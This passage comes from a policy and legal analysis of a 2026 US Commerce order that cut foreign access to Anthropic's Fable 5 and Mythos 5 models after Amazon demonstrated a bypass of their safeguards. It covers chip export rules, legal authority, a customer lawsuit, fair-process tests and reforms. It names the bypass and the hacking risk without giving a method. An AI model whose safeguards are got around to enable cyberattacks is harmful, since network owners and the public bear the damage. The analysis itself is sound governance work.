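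Lobbying and diplomacy together are the best explanation. Huang had asked for the sales, and Trump had something to gain from them in Beijing. Regulatory capture is possible, but we would then expect the favours to continue, and the next important decision went against Nvidia.

### Whether diversion risk meant the same for chips

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, much as Anthropic's foreign customers could use Fable without receiving a copy. On November 19, 2026, Commerce closed much of this gap in its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain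 other countries.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the threshold equals about 758 H200s. A Chinese company could rent fewer than that from one data centre, or from a group of linked ones, without triggering the rule.

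Commerce also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, but exempted American companies that meet reporting requirements. It justified the rule partly on the grounds that rented computing could train and run models for cyber-espionage and other attacks. A similar fear was behind the June letter to Anthropic, so the two measures are comparable in purpose, though not in every detail.

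| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | H200 chips sold to China | Chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Every foreign user, including those in allied countries | Buyers in China | Data centres that supply large amounts of computing |
| How officials judge applications | Presumption of denial under the rule on military-intelligence users | Case by case | Case by case |
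| Time to comply | Hours | No sudden cutoff | 90 days for existing services |
| Main exemptions | None at first | None, but sellers must meet conditions | Recommender systems, such as those of online shops |

Commerce applied a stricter standard to Anthropic's models than to chips. It cut off Britain and Australia from the models overnight over a risk of diversion, but was prepared to approve chip sales to China itself. When it acted against chip diversion in November, it listed five countries for closer control and gave existing data centres three months. South Korea was not on the list, although suspicion of a South Korean company had been one of officials' main worries about Mythos.

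The officials' best reply is that a model can cause harm sooner than a chip. Someone who gets past Fable's safeguards might attack a network the same evening, whereas a company that buys chips needs months, data and skilled engineers to build anything comparable. Officials could therefore take longer to decide about chips. They could also argue that China can already buy Huawei's chips, while nobody in China could supply a model equal to Mythos.

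This justifies acting faster on models, but it does not explain why the standard was so much lower for chips. Anthropic can close an account within minutes of discovering a problem, whereas nobody can recall H200s shipped to Shanghai, and the buyer can use them to train models for years. If diversion is the concern, chips ought to face the stricter test.

The rule's authorship complicates any charge of hypocrisy. Commerce announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents.) Departments rarely disclaim their own rules like this. Commerce may have wanted Nvidia to blame someone else, or the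 Treasury may have wanted the credit. Either way, officials outside Commerce seem to have pushed for tighter control of chips. Bessent's Treasury was involved in November and in the June decision on Fable, so its position in 2026 looks more consistent than that of Lutnick's Commerce.

Politics may also have played a part. Morrison Foerster noted that the rule came amid predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's approach to chip diversion. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested before the release that the rule could help Commerce push back on criticism. Chinese developers' use of foreign data centres had been known for years, so the criticism helps explain why officials acted in November.

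The same rule removed the only entry on the export control list that covered the weights of AI models, the numbers that make up a trained model. Commerce had never enforced that entry, which belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, so removing it doesn't change what anyone can export in practice. But five months after controlling two models by letter, the department has no published standard that developers can use to tell when their next model will need an export licence.

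The uneven standard makes it less likely that diversion alone drove the June order, but it is weak evidence of retaliation. Chip policy was tied to trade talks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, so officials with no grudge against the company might have been just as inconsistent. Diversion may also have been mainly the legal basis for the letter, while Lutnick and his colleagues were more worried about something else. Most accounts of June 11 and 12 are about a safeguard bypass, and the export rules let Commerce demand a licence over military-intelligence use in China but not over a bypass.

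## When a security-based restriction is legitimate

Judging the June order means asking whether Commerce had the legal power to issue it, whether the facts justified it, and whether officials followed a fair process. A release restriction can pass one or two of these tests and fail another. For instance, it can be lawful and justified by the facts but still unfair if officials never let the company answer the case against it.

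Officials had good reason to worry about models as capable as Mythos 5, but Amazon's finding added little to that worry, and the order covered many people who posed no obvious threat. The legal case for the order is uncertain, and there is no public report of a court ruling on it.

### The legal basis of the June 12 letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two powers. One comes from section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Commerce is meant to identify these technologies with other agencies and after public comment. It can then impose interim controls, such as telling a company that it needs a licence. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

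The other power is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, the rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public information about the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some basis for fearing diversion to such users. But the firm calls it unprecedented to restrict every foreign person in the world on these grounds.

Section 744.22 requires little procedure but is aimed at a short list of countries, while section 4817 could support a wider control but requires more procedure. In the June 18 letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published, four members of the House asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export bureau (BIS), later testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review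 and did not need one. That answer is reasonable under section 744.22 but poor under section 4817, unless interim controls can come before officials have identified the technology.

A more basic objection is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The deemed-export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS had also issued earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

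Commerce could reply that access lets outsiders copy a model by distillation, training their own on its answers. Anthropic itself has often warned about this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if this risk does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

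A more promising argument is that some of Fable's answers might themselves be exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as some software for cyberattacks, so an answer telling a foreign user how to build such software might qualify. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains why this would make the dispute over safeguards legally important. There is little reason to block everybody if Anthropic's filters reliably stop the dangerous answers, but Commerce can defend a wider ban as a precaution if they don't.

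This is the best way to connect Amazon's bypass to export law, but it does not match what Lutnick wrote. He restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

Commerce's case is strongest for restricting the model's weights, because anyone who has them can run the model. However, Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees with access. Rozenshtein warns that this control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

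If Commerce persuaded a judge that using Fable amounts to receiving it, Anthropic might have another defence. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and Anthropic had been offering Fable to the general public for three days. This defence would not cover Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

Congress has been considering a bill that would settle the question of remote access by letting Commerce control remote use of items that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House approved it on January 12, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, states that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. This suggests that Commerce lacked the power in June but doesn't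 prove it, since legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about an existing power.

Commerce's November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies is legally safer because it controls the shipment of chips. Shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export, so the rule mostly avoids the question of whether remote use is one too. But the rule also makes claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements, which Morrison Foerster found contestable, so Commerce has not abandoned the broader theory that remote use is an export.

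Sanctions law might not have worked better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them exempts "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, called the letter's legal backing novel and uncertain. Commerce seems to have a good legal case for restricting model weights, an arguable one for restricting dangerous answers, and a weak one for restricting ordinary use of a model over the internet.

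### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic never challenged the June order in court, though a customer did. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) suggests that Anthropic was shrewd not to sue, since cooperating with the government may bring a quicker and better result.

Legion LegalTech, a legal software company in San Jose, California, has some Canadian developers who work in Canada. It sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime. "Existential" sounds exaggerated, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models were still available.

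Legion's legal arguments don't depend on how much harm it suffered. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion also argues that Fable's answers are informational materials. That argument is harder to use here because the protection for such materials is in the sanctions statute, and Lutnick cited export law.

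Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and there is no public report of a ruling since. The government can now argue that the case is moot, meaning that a judge has nothing left to stop. Legion can answer that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement, and that courts do not always let a defendant escape judgement by pausing conduct it could resume. But a judge might prefer to wait for another order, which could rest on different facts.

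Other orders could escape review in the same way. A developer that wants its product back has a strong incentive to settle within weeks, because a lawsuit usually takes months or years. Commerce could then use the same legal theory repeatedly without a court ever ruling on it.

### Whether motive matters

Motive is irrelevant to some legal claims. If export law does not cover remote use of a model, Lutnick had no power to restrict it, even if he was sincere. But free speech claims depend on why officials acted. Judge Rita Lin ruled against the Pentagon in August after finding "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). An appeals court, however, reached a different view of motive in the related case.

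There is a good argument for ignoring the motive behind a sound measure. Suppose a building inspector who hates a landlord closes a block of flats that is about to collapse. The tenants are safer, and the inspector's hatred is no reason to send them back inside. Similarly, an official's dislike of a developer does not make the developer's dangerous model any safer.

The Supreme Court came close to this view in Trump v. Hawaii (2018). President Trump had restricted entry to the United States from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. Opponents pointed to his campaign call for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslims entering the country. The Court upheld the restrictions by five votes to four because national security could reasonably explain them, whatever Trump had said.

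A year later, in Department of Commerce v. New York, the Court did reject a decision because of the reason officials gave for it. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had gone looking for a department to request it. The Court accepted that asking about citizenship was a reasonable choice but found the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back.

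The rulings can be reconciled. In the travel case, the justices reviewed a president's power over immigration and security, where courts are unusually deferential, and several agencies had studied other countries' vetting before Trump acted. In the census case, the Court applied the ordinary rule that an agency must explain itself honestly. Under that ruling, an agency may have reasons besides the one it gives, but its decision can be unlawful if the stated reason is invented.

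Like the travel ban, the June order concerns foreigners and security, but no comparable review supported it. Anthropic would have difficulty using the census ruling, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the administrative law on which that ruling was based.

The facts do not closely match the census case either. They would if officials had first decided to restrict Fable and then asked Amazon to find them a reason. There is no public evidence that officials had already made up their minds, and even if they asked Amazon for feedback on the model, that is a normal request. Officials had reportedly considered export controls before Fable's launch, but their concern then was also security.

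According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. His post shows how much some of the administration disliked the company. But no public account includes him among the people who decided on the order, so his post is weak evidence of why they acted.

World Trade Organization (WTO) law offers a middle position. In Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019), Ukraine challenged Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to reach Central Asia. Russia argued that it had acted for security reasons and that nobody else could review them. A WTO panel held that it could review them. It said a government can decide what its essential security interests are, but must act in good faith. The government has to describe the interest clearly enough to show that it is genuine, and the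 measure must be a plausible way to protect it. Russia still won because its relations with Ukraine had been in a state of emergency since 2014.

That standard is low, but it tests good faith by things outsiders can see. The June order would probably meet the plausibility requirement, since keeping foreigners away from a model that can hack is at least related to preventing foreign attacks. But Lutnick gave little detail about the threat, and the United States might struggle to show the kind of international emergency the panel required. The comparison is only an analogy, because the case was about goods and Fable is closer to a service. The United States also maintains that each country is the sole judge of its own security.

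Officials' motives matter most when they keep their evidence secret, because the people affected cannot check it themselves. Anthropic's customers could not see what the NSA had told the White House, so they had to trust officials to report it fairly. Evidence of a grudge is a good reason to trust them less.

Suspicion of bad motives can also make people less safe, even if it is mistaken, because a company that expects punishment has a reason not to disclose the next bypass. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models.

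An improper motive should therefore not automatically put a dangerous model back on sale. Someone without the grudge should make a fresh decision, and should require stronger evidence. The census case supports part of this approach, because the Court left Commerce free to try again to add the citizenship question if it gave an honest reason.

### Six tests of a fair process

Outsiders can judge how officials made a decision without seeing their secret evidence. These six tests cover most of what lawyers and members of Congress asked about after June 12.

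| Test | Question to ask | What happened in June | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published threshold | Could a developer tell in advance which models would face a restriction? | Officials published no threshold | Fail |
| Evidence | Did the company see the case against it? | Anthropic saw a demonstration of the bypass and a report on it, but the letter gave no specifics | Partial |
| Least restrictive measure | Would something narrower have worked? | The order covered allied countries and Anthropic's own staff | Mostly fail |
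| Equal application | Did similar models get similar treatment? | OpenAI also had to limit a model, but by request | Mostly pass |
| Time limit | Does the measure end unless officials renew it? | It applied "until further notice" | Fail |
| Independent review | Can someone outside the decision check it? | There was no hearing or appeal, and court review is limited | Fail |

The threshold is harder to set for models than for chips. For its November chip rule, Commerce could use processing speed, which engineers know how to calculate, but a model's danger depends on its hacking ability, its safeguards and who can use it. Still, publishing a standard need not slow the government down. The chip rule took effect the day Commerce published it, and the public has until January 19, 2027, to comment, according to Morrison Foerster.

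The House members asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the government's concern and a chance to fix the problem. Seeing Amazon's technique let Anthropic identify what to fix, but did not let it dispute the government's judgement of how dangerous the technique was, which was the main disagreement.

Lutnick's June 26 exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff shows that a narrower order was possible, though the worldwide scope is easier to defend.

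Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days, which makes its lack of a time limit look less serious in hindsight, but nobody knew on June 12 that he would. The withdrawal created a similar problem. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence without saying what would count as a breach, and without promising notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic has its models back, but it can't tell what would lead the government to restrict them again.

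The failure to provide independent review matters most because a reviewer could have caught the other failures. A judge or another agency with access to the classified evidence could have asked why the order covered Anthropic's staff, whether anyone had compared Fable with GPT-5.5, and when the order would end.

### Whether an emergency excuses these failures

Officials can reply that most of these tests are designed for ordinary regulation. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the best version of this argument. If officials believe a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious response is to stop access at once and settle the technical merits later. An attacker may need only hours to do lasting damage, while a customer who wrongly loses access can get it back.

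The argument works well for some of the tests. The government could not have held a public consultation on a Friday afternoon, and a carefully tailored order would have taken longer to write. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that, without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have had no option except a private, one-off letter. Congress is partly responsible for the lack of such rules.

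A time limit is easy to add to an order. A federal judge can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. With the same limit, the June order would have expired on June 26, the day Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5. He would then have had to give reasons for keeping Fable offline for four more days.

Review can also follow an urgent decision, as section 4713 already allows when an agency excludes a supplier. Congress could write a similar procedure for models.

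Officials can also prepare thresholds before an emergency. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to choose one in a panic. Officials had known about Mythos's abilities since April, so they had about two months to decide what to do if someone got past a model's safeguards.

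The emergency argument also gets weaker each day. It reasonably explains why the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes, but it doesn't explain well why the government published no reasons in the following 18 days or in the months since.

### Proposals for reform

Most critics of the June order want clearer rules, but they disagree about how much power the government should have. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two policy analysts who favour light regulation, warning that unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants Congress to pass an AI governance framework so that AI policy is breaking news less often.

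The developers want a predictable procedure. In June, Amodei wanted the power to block models to come with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (quoted by Rozenshtein). He proposed that power again in November. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, it asked for "a repeatable process for future model releases" (quoted by Mayer Brown), a phrase so vague that it could describe a process that suits OpenAI.

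The settlement produced a more practical idea, a common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Spencer Fane. They are modelling it on the system that security engineers use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. It might have helped on June 12, when Amodei called the bypass narrow and officials called it grave. But these companies all sell or host AI models and would benefit from low scores, so an independent party should check the scores.

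The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give Commerce clearer legal authority but would do much less for fairness. Its test, a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, leaves officials to decide what counts as serious. If it became law without further safeguards, Commerce could send another letter like the one in June and would have a better chance of winning in court. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill deal more directly with models. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval to block a model, though its high standard of proof might leave a dangerous model on sale.

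Just Security suggests that Commerce publish guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and how likely other models are to have the same problem. This would need no new law. Commerce could leave out the details of an unpatched bypass and still tell developers what to fix.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every important decision about a frontier model be recorded before anyone acts on it. The record would name who made the decision and show who objected. An outside supervisor would read all of it, and the public would get a summary. Officials could classify the record's contents but could not hide that it exists.

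Rosenbacke and colleagues mainly have AI companies in mind, but they want regulators to answer the same questions. A record of the June order would show who had compared Fable with other models, and whether anyone had argued for leaving out Anthropic's staff. It would also protect officials who acted in good faith, because the reasons for a reasonable decision would be on file even if it turned out badly. But the plan begins with voluntary publication, and an administration that kept its whole review framework private is unlikely to publish such a record voluntarily.

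| Proposal | Main problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Severity scale for bypasses | Disagreement about how serious a finding is | Which score justifies a restriction, and who decides |
| Remote Access Security Act | Doubt about Commerce's legal power | Thresholds, evidence, time limits and review |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Lack of a threshold and of independent review | Dangerous models that fall below its high bar |
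| Public guidance from Commerce | Developers' uncertainty about what to fix | Independent review |
| Decision records | Hidden reasons and unclear responsibility | How to make an unwilling government keep them |

A law that combined these ideas could let Commerce stop a model for 14 days if a named official signed the order. The official would have to give the company the evidence, in a classified setting if necessary, and a judge would decide whether to extend the order. That would preserve the speed officials say they need. The difficult part would be setting the standard the judge applies, since officials would want to act on a reasonable fear and Anthropic's draft requires much more.

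### The view from abroad

Foreign users of Fable were not involved in the dispute and got no warning. According to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still testing the models, so the order interrupted a friendly government's search for weaknesses in the safeguards. Axios reported that the loss of access had also set back the cyber capabilities of American allies.

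Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, responded to the order by comparing AI to electricity and warning that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug the country. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the order a "wake-up call". In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that Britain had put AI safety ahead of building its own AI industry.

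They probably exaggerated the immediate harm. Few hospitals can have come to depend on a model within three days of its release, and Anthropic's other models still worked. Their concern about the future is harder to dismiss. A hospital in Manchester would suffer the same damage whether American officials switched off its software out of sincere fear, as a favour to Amazon or to punish Anthropic, so proving that the government had good motives would not reassure foreign customers much.

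The politicians' remedy is "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing that a country controls itself. France already has Mistral, but building a rival to the best American models would be slow and expensive. It would also provide only partial independence, because most developers train their models on Nvidia chips, which American export controls also cover. A European government with a model like Mythos would also have to decide whom to trust with it, as Washington did.

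Advance notice and an exemption for trusted allies would do more in the short term. When Fable became available worldwide again, Mythos 5 was still limited to American organisations. A hospital or power company in an allied country may need to find flaws in its software just as much as an American one does.

Businesses also have to prepare for another order. Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so it could collect information about users' citizenship, according to HSF Kramer. If the company can check nationality, a future order might cut off foreign customers but spare Americans. Greenberg Traurig warns that a firm may use a restricted model without realising it, because its internal tools can send requests to the model automatically.

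The cheapest protection is a second supplier, and Spencer Fane thinks customers' contracts may start to require developers to show that a substitute is ready. A foreign company that wants a model Washington cannot switch off could download one and run it on its own computers. DeepSeek offers such models for free, so an order that Lutnick justified partly by the danger from China could send customers to a Chinese developer.
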